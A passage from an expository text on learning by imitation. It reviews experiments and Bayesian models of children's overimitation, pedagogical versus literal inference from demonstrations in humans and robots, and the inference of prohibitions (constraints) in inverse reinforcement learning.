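Paulus and others proposed a motor explanation. Infants have to put their hands on the table to lean forward, so they may copy more readily when the adult's hands are on the table too. In one test, the researchers fastened the blanket with a large button, which left the adult's hands free but hidden, and infants copied less. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that infants may not know what a button does, so they may have thought the adult was holding the blanket. The motor explanation also does not easily explain why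 infants who had got used to the blanket copied an adult whose hands were nowhere near the table.

More recent studies did not find the original difference. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children, and 46% copied the head touch whether or not they had seen the adult's hands. In this version the adult didn't shiver or say she was cold, which may have made it harder to see why she needed the blanket. Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues (2017), in *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction*, tracked the eyes of 34 infants and did not reproduce the difference in copying either. Their results also did not support the distraction account, since infants looked at the head touch about equally in both conditions.

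Age might explain part of the conflict. Gellén and Buttelmann (2019), in *Rational imitation declines within the second year of life*, report that the effect fades as infants get older. That could explain why Heimann's group of about 16 months showed no effect, but the group of about 13 months showed none either.

Reviews still present the finding as settled. *Popperian Dogs* (Huber, 2026) describes it alongside a similar result with dogs, which copied another dog's awkward use of a paw unless that dog had a ball in her mouth. Several laboratories have obtained the original difference with infants, so it is probably not a fluke, but it depends on details of the procedure that nobody has identified. Even when the difference appears, it does not show what the infants were thinking.

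### Sequences and their endings

Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows what a 14-month-old already believes about lamps, heads and blankets, or what a preschooler already believes about puzzle boxes. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* by using toys that gave no clue to how they worked and controlling the evidence that children saw.

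Each child also saw several different demonstrations. Someone who watches a person make one peanut butter sandwich may think that wiping one's hands is part of the recipe. After a few sandwiches, the observer can see that the person always unscrews the lid but only sometimes wipes their hands. In most earlier experiments, including those with puzzle boxes, the adult performed the same sequence every time, so the child had no variation to learn from.

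The model describes a learner who tries to infer from such demonstrations what makes a toy play music. The learner considers only whole sequences of actions and their endings, so if an adult does A, then B, then C, and the music starts, the possible causes are ABC, BC and C. If doing D, then B, then C also works, the only new candidate is DBC.

A toy may have more than one cause, so each hypothesis is a set of sequences, any of which always starts the music. The set {ABC, DBC} means that starting the music takes three actions, the first of which can be either A or D. The set {BC} means that B followed by C is enough, whatever comes before. The likelihood is 1 if the set correctly predicts every success and failure so far, and 0 otherwise.

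The prior has two parameters. The first, *p*, controls how many causes the learner expects, and a value below 0.5 means few. The second, β, controls how far the learner expects longer sequences to be causes, and a value above 0 favors them. Buchsbaum and colleagues interpret a high β as a belief that adults rarely add useless steps. The chance that a hypothesis includes a given sequence of *n* actions is

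1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × e^(−β(*n* − 2)))

With *p* at 0.1 and β at 1.4, the values that best fit the children's behavior, this gives about 0.31 for a sequence of three actions, 0.10 for two and 0.03 for one. The two parameters can favor different conclusions. After ABC and DBC have both worked, a learner who expects few causes will lean toward BC, which explains both successes by itself, while a learner who thinks adults don't waste effort will lean toward ABC and DBC.

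Finally, the model specifies how the learner turns beliefs into actions. If the learner knew the right set, it would pick one of the sequences in that set at random. Because it is unsure, it averages over all the sets, weighting each by its posterior probability. It therefore chooses the most likely sequence more often than any other, but not always.

### Why BC wins

Suppose the learner has seen ABC work and then DBC work. Buchsbaum and colleagues calculate the following probabilities that it will try each sequence under two different priors.

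| Prior | ABC | DBC | BC | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sets equally likely (*p* = 0.5, β = 0) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Few causes, few useless steps (*p* = 0.1, β = 1.4) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

Four candidate sequences can form 16 sets, counting the empty one. Thirteen of these fit both successes: the 12 that contain BC or C, and {ABC, DBC}. Under the first prior, all 13 are equally likely. A learner that picks a sequence at random from a set will still pick ABC less often than BC or C, because BC and C can each explain both successes alone, whereas ABC explains only the first and so always shares its set with another sequence.

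The second prior breaks the tie between BC and C in favor of BC, the longer sequence. The most probable set is now {ABC, DBC}, at about 41%, with {BC} at about 22%. BC is still the most likely choice, although nobody has performed it on its own, because a learner who believes in {ABC, DBC} divides its tries between two sequences, while one who believes in {BC} always performs BC. BC also gains some probability from larger sets that include it. The learner still copies one of the two full sequences 57% of the time.

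Failures are much more informative. If ABC works and DBC does not, the failure rules out DBC, BC and C. Only ABC is left, so its probability is 1 under either prior.

By contrast, seeing the same success again adds no information. Applying the second prior to ABC alone gives a 74% chance that the learner will copy all three actions and a 21% chance that it will try BC. These numbers would be the same after ten identical demonstrations, because every set that predicted the first success also predicts the other nine. This matches the puzzle-box results, where children watched the same routine and mostly copied all of it.

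### What children did with the toy

For the first experiment, Buchsbaum and colleagues recruited 81 children with an average age of four and a half. The toy was either a blue ball with rubbery bumps or a stuffed toy with rings and tabs. The experimenter said it played music, but she hadn't played with it yet and didn't know how to make it go. She then tried five sequences of three actions, performing each sequence twice, and acted pleased when the music played and disappointed when it didn't.

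Each child saw one of three patterns. In the ABC pattern, ABC was the only sequence that worked. In the BC pattern, three sequences ending in BC worked, and two sequences failed, both ending in C without B just before it. In the C pattern, the experimenter performed the same sequences as in the BC pattern, but all of them worked. The researchers balanced the patterns so that each action appeared equally often in each position. A child who only counted actions would have learned the same thing from all three patterns.

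The child then had a turn. An experimenter controlled the music remotely and played it as soon as the child performed C, whatever the child had done before. The table shows how many children did each thing first, where "full sequence" means any three-action sequence that had worked in the demonstration.

| What the child did first | ABC pattern | BC pattern | C pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 20 | 10 | 8 |
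| BC only | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| C only | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Something else | 4 | 10 | 11 |

Seven children who saw the BC pattern left out the first action and did B and C, compared with one child who saw the ABC pattern. None of the children who saw the C pattern did this, and eight of them went straight to C. If children automatically treated all of an adult's deliberate actions as causes, as Lyons and colleagues proposed, they should have copied the full sequence whatever the pattern. These children shortened the sequence where the evidence allowed it, mostly to the right length.

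The effect is clear but not large. Even with the BC pattern, more children copied a full sequence than performed only BC. The model comes close, with a 51% chance of a full sequence and a 49% chance of BC. This is because the learner is about 79% sure by this point that BC works, but many of the sets of causes that contain BC also contain ABC, DBC or EBC, and the learner sometimes picks one of those. A child could therefore copy an unnecessary first step without believing it was necessary.

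Across the three patterns, the correlation between the model's predictions and the children's choices was 0.93. Buchsbaum and colleagues chose *p* and β to fit these same choices, so the correlation is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Of the 81 children, 25 did something else, such as inventing a new combination. This was more common when the evidence was mixed, so some of them may have been exploring. Each child had only one turn that counted, so nobody can tell whether each child weighed several possibilities, as the model's learner does, or was sure of one answer, with the answer varying between children.

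### When the adult knows how the toy works

In the second experiment, 27 new children saw the BC pattern from an experimenter who presented herself as a teacher. She said, "I'm going to show you how it works," and told them that she would show some things that made music and some that didn't. After each sequence she said "See?" as if she had expected the result. The actions and outcomes were the same as before.

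None of these children did BC alone, compared with seven of the 27 who watched the experimenter who didn't know. Fourteen copied a full sequence and 13 did something else, each up from ten. The main change was therefore the loss of the short version, with a smaller rise in full copying. Buchsbaum and colleagues took the comparison group from the first experiment rather than testing the two groups side by side, but they used the same toys and sequences for both.

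Someone who doesn't know how the toy works may well start with a pointless action, but a helpful teacher who knew that B and C were enough would probably have shown just B and C at some point. Suppose this teacher would still put a useless action first half of the time. The chance of doing so in all three successful sequences is then 1/8, compared with 1 if the toy needs three actions. Three successes from a teacher therefore multiply the odds that the toy needs three actions by eight, while the same successes from someone who is guessing do not change the odds.

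In the full model, a teacher chooses demonstrations according to how strongly they would lead a learner to the right answer. The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with what children did, with *p* and β unchanged from the first experiment. This is a better test than the first one because the parameters were fixed beforehand, though it still uses only a few proportions from 27 children.

On this account, overimitation is a sensible response to a teacher. It fails only when the teacher does not behave as teachers should, for example when an experimenter deliberately adds useless steps. The adults in earlier puzzle-box studies rarely said whether they knew how the box worked, but they may have seemed to be teaching when they looked at the child or pointed.

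Another drawback of this trust is that instruction limits children's spontaneous exploration and discovery, as Bonawitz, Shafto and others found in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2011). *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes* (Buchsbaum, Seiver and colleagues, 2012) cites this as evidence that a demonstrator's intention to teach affects how children explore a new toy. If a knowledgeable teacher shows one thing a toy does and stops, the child can infer that there is nothing else to find.

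Suppose a toy is equally likely to have one function or two, and a teacher who knew of a second would show it nine times out of ten. When the teacher shows only one, the probability of a second drops from 50% to about 9%, so a child has little reason to keep looking. A passerby who sets off the first function by accident gives no evidence about a second, so the probability stays at 50%. A teacher's choices can therefore lead a child both to copy the steps the teacher includes and to ignore functions the teacher leaves out.

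### Toddlers and capuchins

An adult may also know what she is doing without trying to teach anyone. *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information* (Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues, 2025) compared 39 children aged three to five with 21 capuchin monkeys. Each watched someone perform two actions, and then a reward came out. The researchers varied how plausibly the first action helped, and whether the demonstrator seemed to be acting on purpose or communicating with the learner.

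Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020) used the same task with 42 toddlers and described it in more detail in *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*. The box dispensed stickers, and only the second action, B, was necessary. The first action, A, was either on the same box or on a separate box that didn't touch it. One demonstrator faced sideways and read a clipboard while she worked the controls. Another watched what she was doing but ignored the child. The third made eye contact, called the child by name and said "look!"

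In the model, the clipboard reader picks actions at random, so her choice is not evidence about the box. Someone who wants the sticker picks at random from whatever works. If B is enough, B and AB both work, so she does AB about half the time. If both actions are necessary, she always does AB. Seeing her do AB therefore doubles the odds that A is necessary. A teacher would avoid misleading the learner, so seeing AB from a teacher raises the odds even more.

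Three- to five-year-olds behaved much like a learner who makes all of these distinctions. They copied both actions after a teacher's demonstration even when A was on the separate box, but were less likely to copy an implausible A from someone who was ignoring them. Overall, they performed both actions 67% of the times they got a sticker.

Toddlers between 18 and 30 months performed A first on only 12% of such occasions. They did it less when A was on the separate box, so they had some idea of what could cause what, but the teacher's eye contact and speech made no significant difference. In the model that best fitted their behavior, toddlers strongly expected a single action to be enough. That expectation could have hidden any effect of teaching, and Tecwyn and colleagues note that earlier experiments in which toddlers responded to such cues had used only one action. The result still fits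 poorly with the view of Király and colleagues that infants treat these cues as the start of a lesson from early on.

The capuchins also learned from the demonstrations, and both the plausibility of the first action and the demonstrator's communicative cues affected their copying. Buchsbaum and colleagues conclude that children may nevertheless be unique in taking such cues as a sign that someone is teaching them. If so, the chimpanzees that gave up the useless steps on a transparent box may have understood the box as well as the children did, but had no reason to think the demonstrator was teaching them.

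### Adding "this is simply how it is done"

In all of these models, a hypothesis is a claim about what makes the music play or the sticker come out, so it covers only whether a step is instrumental. If a child copies a useless first action, the models can explain this as uncertainty about the mechanism or as a choice among several sequences that all work. They cannot represent a child who knows the action does nothing and thinks people should do it anyway.

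Buchsbaum and colleagues recognize this possibility at the end of their 2011 paper. They suggest that repeated actions with no obvious physical result may lead children to suspect a social purpose, and that children could learn manners and rituals this way. Their model does not include this idea, but adding a rough version takes only one more hypothesis.

Suppose a child watches an adult tap a transparent box and then open its door, and can see that the tap does nothing. Under a model that considers only causes, the child has almost no reason to tap. But suppose there is a 5% chance that tapping is a custom, part of how people open such boxes. The adult will always tap if it is a custom, and we can assume she otherwise taps 20% of the time, out of habit or for fun. Each demonstration that includes the tap then multiplies the odds of a custom by five, so the probability rises to about 21%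 after one demonstration and about 87% after three.

Here the second and third identical demonstrations turn a faint suspicion into near certainty, though they added nothing for the learner who considers only causes. The 20% is a guess. As with the rain in the shop's emails, the learner gains little from repetition if this adult would tap every box anyway.

On the fitted prior, a learner who has seen only ABC copies all three actions 74% of the time. This falls to about 15% if someone then gets music with BC alone. But getting music without A is not evidence for or against a custom, so a learner who suspects one has no reason to change its mind. Adding the custom hypothesis therefore makes it easier to explain why nearly all the children in the daxing study kept copying after the puppet's shortcut.

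Variation in the demonstrations can rule out only some customs. The first action in the BC pattern varied among A, D and E, so no rule can require people to begin with A. But the demonstrations are consistent with a rule that one should do three things to the toy. The 14 children who copied a full sequence from the teacher may have thought that the toy needed three actions, or that three actions were the proper way to play with it. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because the turn ended with the music and nobody watched how the children reacted to a player who used fewer actions.

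The extra hypothesis also makes the model harder to prove wrong, much like the first explanation of the head touch, because any useless step that a child copies could count as a suspected custom. One way to test the hypothesis is to watch how other people respond when someone leaves the step out. Suppose that, if tapping is a custom, onlookers object to an omission 60% of the time. A newcomer who doesn't know about the tap opens the door without it, and nobody objects. The probability of a custom falls from 87% to about 72%, and after three omissions without an objection it is about 30%.

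## Showing a task compared with doing it: a coloured-tile game

The children who copied a whole sequence from a knowledgeable teacher seem to have assumed that she chose it to inform them. Other researchers have expressed this assumption in equations and tested it on adults and computer programs. The assumption lets a learner get more out of a single example, but it also leads to confident mistakes when the learner is only watching someone work.

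### Choosing numbers to teach a rule

Suppose someone wants to teach the rule "even numbers" with three examples. They could give 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. A computer drawing even numbers at random, with repeats allowed, would be equally likely to produce either list. But the first list teaches the rule badly, because most learners would conclude that the rule is "the number 2". The second list rules that out and also shows that a number's size and how many digits it has do not matter.

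*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses this case to explain a theory of teaching by example from *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014). The theory has one equation for the teacher and one for the learner. Here *d* is a set of examples, *h* is a rule, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ Learner(*h* | *d*)^α

Learner(*h* | *d*) ∝ Teacher(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*)

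The teacher prefers examples that would make the learner believe the right rule. The exponent α sets the strength of this preference. At 0, the teacher picks at random among sets of examples that fit the rule; at 1, it picks each set with probability proportional to how convincing it is; and at very high values, it always picks the most convincing set. The learner applies Bayes' rule, using the probability that the teacher would choose the observed examples under each rule as the likelihood.

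Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random and work out what a learner would conclude from each set. One then works out what a teacher who foresaw those conclusions would choose, what a learner who foresaw that choice would conclude, and so on until the numbers stop changing. Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's choices resemble the result, not that people go through these rounds in their heads.

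In one experiment, 18 students taught the position of a rectangle by choosing two points, which a computer marked as inside or outside. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were close to the edge, where they are most informative. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with two inside points near the corners, but learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

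### A doer, an observer and a teacher

When a teacher demonstrates a task, the example is a sequence of actions, and the learner has to work out the reward function behind it. Ho and colleagues model this in three steps.

They begin with a doer, who knows the reward function *R* and is simply trying to collect reward. In situation *s*, the doer chooses action *a* with probability

Doing(*a* | *s*, *R*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/λ) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*′)/λ)

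*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the doer can expect after taking that action and acting as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting slightly less. The sum runs over all the available actions. Under this rule, called a softmax or Boltzmann policy, the doer mostly picks the best action but sometimes picks a worse one, and mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. The temperature, λ, controls how often the doer makes mistakes. Near 0 the doer always picks the best action, and at very high values it picks at random. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of the actions along it.

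An observer who watches the doer can then use Bayes' rule to infer the reward function:

Observing(*R* | path) = Doing(path | *R*) × P(*R*) / Σ Doing(path | *R*′) × P(*R*′)

This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Finally, a teacher who knows how the observer reasons picks the path that would best convince the observer:

Showing(path | *R*) = Observing(*R* | path)^α / Σ Observing(*R* | path′)^α

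This last equation does not include the path's reward. Ho and colleagues keep the teacher from wandering forever by limiting path length and leaving out paths that a doer would almost never take.

### The direct path and the detour

Suppose two paths lead across a grid to a goal. The direct path uses only white tiles, which everyone knows are safe. The detour is longer and crosses an orange tile, which is safe under rule R1 but deducts points under rule R2. A doer takes the direct path 90% of the time under R1, only because it is shorter, and 99% of the time under R2. These are the softmax probabilities with λ = 1 if the direct path is worth 2.2 points more than the detour under R1 and 4.6 points more under R2.

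A *literal learner* assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task, while a *pedagogic learner* assumes that the demonstrator chose the path in order to teach. The table gives the probabilities when both learners start at even odds and the teacher's exponent is 1.

| | Direct path | Detour over orange |
|---|---|---|
| Doer takes it if orange is safe (R1) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Doer takes it if orange costs points (R2) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
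| Literal learner's belief in R1 after seeing it | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Teacher takes it if orange is safe (R1) | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Teacher takes it if orange costs points (R2) | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Pedagogic learner's belief in R1 after seeing it | 0.29 | 0.82 |

A doer is ten times as likely to take the detour across the orange tile under R1 as under R2, so the detour convinces a literal learner that orange is safe. A teacher of R1 therefore takes it about 66% of the time, compared with 10% for a doer. A pedagogic learner expects that a teacher of R1 will probably take the detour, so if the demonstrator takes the direct path, the learner lowers its belief in R1 to 0.29.

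The pedagogic learner is also a little less sure of R1 than the literal learner after a detour, because a teacher with an exponent of 1 is careless enough to take the detour 15% of the time even when teaching R2. With an exponent of 5, a teacher of R1 takes the detour 96% of the time. A pedagogic learner who expects such a careful teacher gives R1 a probability of about 0.04 after the direct path and over 0.99 after the detour. If the exponent stays at 1 but teacher and learner keep adjusting to each other, the teacher ends up taking the path that suits the rule (the detour for R1, the direct path for R2) 77% of the time, and the learner who sees that path is 77% sure of the right rule.

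All of this depends on the demonstrator intending to teach. Suppose instead that they know orange is safe and just want to get home. Nine times out of ten they take the direct path. That path is nearly as likely under one rule as under the other, so the literal learner's belief correctly hardly changes. The pedagogic learner, however, concludes that stepping on orange probably loses points, and so begins to learn a false rule from someone who wasn't thinking about the orange tile.

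Watching more walks makes this worse. If this person takes nine direct paths and one detour, a literal learner who sees all ten walks is 81% sure that orange is safe. A pedagogic learner who treats each walk as a separate lesson puts the probability at about 0.1%.

A literal learner makes the opposite mistake with a real teacher. When a teacher of R2 takes the direct path to show that people should keep off orange, the literal learner's belief in R2 rises only to 0.52, compared with 0.71 for the pedagogic learner. A learner this unsure may miss the rule and treat orange as safe.

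People also infer too much when they wrongly think someone is teaching them. Shafto and colleagues showed 84 people three lines of different lengths, all examples of a "widget", and asked how likely lines of other lengths were to be widgets too. Some people saw lines that an earlier participant had picked for teaching, and others saw lines picked at random. In each group, the researchers told some people the truth about how the lines had been picked and told the others the opposite.

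People who believed that a teacher had picked the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths. The range was narrowest when the lines were random but people thought a teacher had chosen them. Nearly half of the real teachers had chosen a short, a medium and a long line to mark out the range, whereas three random lines tend to be close to the average. Someone who expects a teacher's selection will therefore assume that the longest of three random lines is about as long as a widget can be.

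### What people do when they are showing

Ho and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people act differently when they are teaching. In one, the reward was at one of three places on a grid, labeled %, # and &. Half of the participants earned a bonus for reaching it. The others earned a bonus based on how well a partner later did on the same task. The partner would see their moves but did not know where the reward was. Ho and colleagues analyzed data from 59 people.

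A person heading for & could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first looks at first like heading for #, so going up first is clearer. People showing the task took the clearer kind of path to & or % an average of 1.82 times per goal, out of a possible three, compared with 1.05 times for people doing it. The people showing did this even though stepping on the goal would have revealed its location anyway. They also swerved more on the way to #, which the model had not predicted.

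The other experiment used coloured tiles. A yellow goal tile was worth 10 points and white tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe, worth 0, or dangerous, worth −2, which gives eight possible reward functions. Each point was worth two cents. Dangerous tiles carried a penalty but were not forbidden, so a player could cross one if the shortcut was worth the lost points.

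The 58 people whose data Ho and colleagues used first practiced with all eight reward functions. They then played each one again, this time knowing which colors were safe. Half played only for points. The other half were also told that another person would watch their moves, without seeing the points, and use what they learned on a new grid. The points that person earned would add to the player's own bonus.

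Doers took efficient routes. Showers visited more of the safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when they could have stepped onto white ones, and looped back and forth where two safe colors met. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for doers. The pedagogic model fitted the showers better than a model of a doer did, even when the modeled doer was allowed to act more randomly, so the showers were not just wandering. They also won about as many points as the doers, since extra steps lost no points.

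The people showing the task made these loops on purpose, to inform the observer, whereas earlier incidental features, such as the rain in the shop's emails, got into the demonstration by accident. The loops are still incidental, because nobody would want the observer to walk in circles too. A learner who copied the path tile by tile would mistake the loops for part of the task.

Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to a standard IRL method, which looks for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable. The method is a literal learner because it assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task. It still came closer to the true reward function with the showers' paths than with the doers', and the same was true of paths that the researchers generated from the two models. But Ho and colleagues allowed only the goal tile to have a positive value. Without that restriction,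 the method might have inferred that orange tiles earned points when someone kept going back to them.

### Which mistake costs more

A robot that learns from people usually can't tell whether a particular person is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is safer to assume that the person is teaching or that they aren't. In their main example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who is just walking uses both surfaces equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

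The robot sees a person walking on the pavement. If the robot is a literal learner and people never walk on forbidden grass, its belief that the grass is allowed falls from one in two to one in three. A pedagogic robot becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. If the person wasn't teaching, one walk on the pavement doesn't justify that certainty.

Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff, such as the accuracy of what the robot learns:

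pedagogic robot with teacher ≥ literal robot with teacher ≥ literal robot with doer ≥ pedagogic robot with doer

The proof needs only the definitions and the assumption that a teacher's attempt to help a literal robot at least does no harm. The pedagogic robot is the best response to a teacher, so no other robot does better with one. Under the assumption, a literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a doer. The literal robot is the best response to a doer, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with one. So mistaking a doer for a teacher is at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for a doer.

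The orange tile follows this ranking. The next table gives the geometric average of the probability that each learner assigns to the true rule after one path, when the two rules are equally common. Confident mistakes lower this average sharply.

| | Demonstrator is teaching | Demonstrator is just doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic learner | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Literal learner | 0.54 | 0.51 |

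A learner that had seen no demonstrations would score 0.50. The pedagogic learner therefore does worse after watching a doer than if it had not watched, while the literal learner improves whether the demonstrator is doing the task or showing it.

The ranking alone is not enough to decide which robot to build, because it compares two mistakes that involve different people, and a designer has to choose one robot for all demonstrators. The pedagogic robot does better with teachers and the literal robot does better with doers, so the choice depends on what share of demonstrators are teaching. With the scores above, the pedagogic robot is the better choice only if that share is more than about 56%.

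Milli and Dragan's results with real people are a stronger argument for the literal robot. They used the paths from the coloured-tile experiment and had each robot guess which of the eight reward functions was correct. As expected, a pedagogic robot learning from people simply doing the task was significantly less accurate than a literal robot learning from people showing it. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach. Although this difference was not significant, the pedagogic robot should have had a clear advantage, as it did with simulated teachers.

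Part of the reason is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so as the teacher model predicts. The doer model better described 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the teacher model better described only 70.0% of the people showing it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% followed the teacher model and the rest just did the task, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still ahead in that simulation, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

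Milli and Dragan tried giving the robot a better model of people, one that mixed teaching and doing. It predicted the moves of people showing the task far better than a model of either alone, but the robot's guesses did not improve. They point out that predicting what people will do is a different problem from inferring why they did it. The inference depends only on how much more likely a path is under one rule than under another. In a small example with nine observations, one model predicts the observations four times as well as another but gives the correct explanations a lower joint probability, 0.125 compared with 0.148.

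Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, and perhaps simpler, so that people can predict what a robot will conclude. In their results, most of the benefit of teaching came from what the person did, and a literal robot could get that benefit.

### Learners who can't tell whether anyone is teaching

Human observers also learn more from the teacher's choices than from being told that the demonstrator is trying to communicate. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), new participants saw the paths from the same 58 people and judged which colors were safe. The odds of a correct judgment were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing the task as when the demonstrator had only been doing it. Telling participants that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14.

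On Milli and Dragan's account, this instruction should have hurt people who were watching someone just do the task. Ho and colleagues found no sign that its effect depended on whether the path came from someone doing the task or showing it. One possible reason is that people don't fully commit to the assumption that they are being taught. Ho and colleagues' model includes an observer that has to infer whether it is being taught. When given the real paths, this observer learned more from people showing the task, and was more likely to conclude that they were trying to inform it.

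Suppose a learner thinks there is a 50% chance that the demonstrator is teaching. A detour raises that to about 88%, because few people would go out of their way to cross an orange tile for no reason. A direct path lowers it to about 39%, and the learner's belief that orange is safe falls to about 0.40, between the literal learner's 0.48 and the pedagogic learner's 0.29. This learner still makes the pedagogic learner's mistake, but to a lesser degree.

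The teacher in this later model weighs the reward from a path against what the path will lead an observer to believe, so it won't take a detour that gives up a lot of reward to teach something trivial. Ho and colleagues tested this with 80 new participants in a game where showing an observer how the tiles worked could mean losing points. Green "jumper" tiles could throw a player two squares forward instead of one. Strong jumpers did this three times in four, and weak ones did it one time in four. A player who landed on a red tile lost 10 points.

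People who had to show a partner whether the jumpers were strong made more jumps than people who were just playing, and a larger share of their jumps risked landing on red. Even a failed risky jump can inform the partner, because only someone who believed the jumpers were strong would be likely to try it, but only if the partner thinks about what the player was trying to do. A model of teaching in which the observer looked only at where the player landed did not predict the extra risks. New observers again judged the jumpers more accurately from games played to show a partner than from ordinary games, but this time telling observers that the player was communicating made no difference.

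Ho and colleagues also used the model to reproduce Király and colleagues' results with the forehead and the lamp. On this account, an adult who addresses the infant while her hands are free must want the infant to notice that she used her forehead. Some later studies did not find the same pattern, so the model's fit to these results adds little support to the theory.

### Artificial teachers and a cluttered kitchen

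Pedagogic learners do well when their designers also control the teacher. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to teach another arm how to arrange three blocks. If a green and a red block are side by side and the teacher moves a blue block to the green one, the learner can't tell whether blue was supposed to be near green or near red. The teacher can avoid this ambiguity by moving the green block to the blue one instead.

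The researchers trained the teacher to find such solutions by rewarding it for correctly guessing its own goal from its own movements. They trained some of the learners in the same way. Pairs in which both the teacher and the learner had this training learned faster and confused fewer goals than ordinary pairs, especially when there were few demonstrations. An earlier version of the work, *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), also reports that this training helps a learner whose tutor is pedagogical. But these teachers behaved as the learners' designers intended and told the learner whether it had guessed the right goal, and people teaching a robot may do neither.

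A teacher can also do all of the adapting, as Milli and Dragan recommend. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary IRL learner that made no adjustment for being taught. The teacher observed the learner's current behavior and chose the next demonstration to correct it. In a driving simulator, the learner improved much faster than with randomly chosen demonstrations, even when the teacher had only a rough estimate of the learner's behavior and didn't know how it learned.

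A teacher who can speak could just say that orange is safe. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared language with demonstrations in a teaching game. It found that differences in how teacher and learner perceived things reduced the effectiveness of language more than that of demonstrations, but that demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

Even a single video of a real person handling real objects can contain actions that a robot should not copy. Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, recorded 96 videos of people cooking in a mock kitchen. In some of them, a person moves a box of crackers into the storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. The person may want the crackers in storage, or the box may just have been in the way. If it was in the way, moving it was only a step toward placing the bowl, and a robot in a kitchen with a clear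 counter should leave the crackers alone.

Their method compares the path of the box with the most efficient path that would have put it in storage and the most efficient path that would have cleared the way for the bowl. The purpose that makes the actual movement look more efficient is judged more likely. The method identified the exact goal in 47% of tests, compared with 26% for the best earlier approach. A method that counted everything true at the end of the video as part of the goal never identified the goal exactly.

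Huang and colleagues justify this approach by assuming that people in demonstrations want to make their goals clear. But their calculation measures only how efficient each movement was, as a literal learner would when watching someone who was simply cooking.

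## Inferring a prohibition from the route not taken

In the mock kitchen, Huang and colleagues inferred a movement's purpose from its efficiency. When the learner already knows the purpose, an inefficient movement can suggest a prohibition. Someone who walks around a lawn when cutting across it would get them home faster may be obeying a rule against walking on the grass.

### Too many rewards fit

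As with the shop manager's emails, ordinary IRL would find too many reward functions that explain the walk around the lawn. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the extreme case, a reward function that is zero everywhere. It fits any route because it makes all routes equally good. Other functions that fit the walk include a reward for being on the path and a penalty, small or large, for stepping on the grass.

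These explanations predict the same route today but different routes on other days. Suppose a walker loses three points for stepping on the grass. They will usually go around it, but they will run across it to catch a train worth ten points. A walker who treats the grass as forbidden will go around it and miss the train. Researchers call this kind of prohibition a *constraint*, a state or action that is ruled out however much reward it would bring. Scobee and Sastry argue that a simple reward plus a few constraints often describes behavior more briefly than one complicated reward function does.

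Their definition covers more than norms, though. In their car example, one constraint is a speed limit of 100 km/h and another is the engine's maximum acceleration of 4 m/s². Breaking the speed limit would be a fault, while exceeding the engine's limit is impossible. The car never does either, and the method treats the two constraints alike.

### Three ways home

Scobee and Sastry assume that the learner knows the reward function and how the world works. They then ask which constraints would make the demonstrations most likely. For a set of constraints *C*, the probability of a route that breaks none of them is

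P(route | *C*) = exp(*R*(route)) / *Z*(*C*)

and the probability of any other route is zero. *R* is the total reward along the route, and *Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(*R*) over all the routes that *C* allows. This is the softmax rule from the coloured-tile game, applied to whole routes. It is called the maximum-entropy model because, of all the distributions that match the demonstrator's average behavior, it is the most random and so adds the fewest assumptions.

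Suppose there are three ways home. Crossing the grass has a reward of −1, the path −2 and the road −3, because each is longer than the last. The learner sees three walks, all on the path.

| Rule | Grass | Path | Road | Chance of three walks on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| Grass forbidden | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
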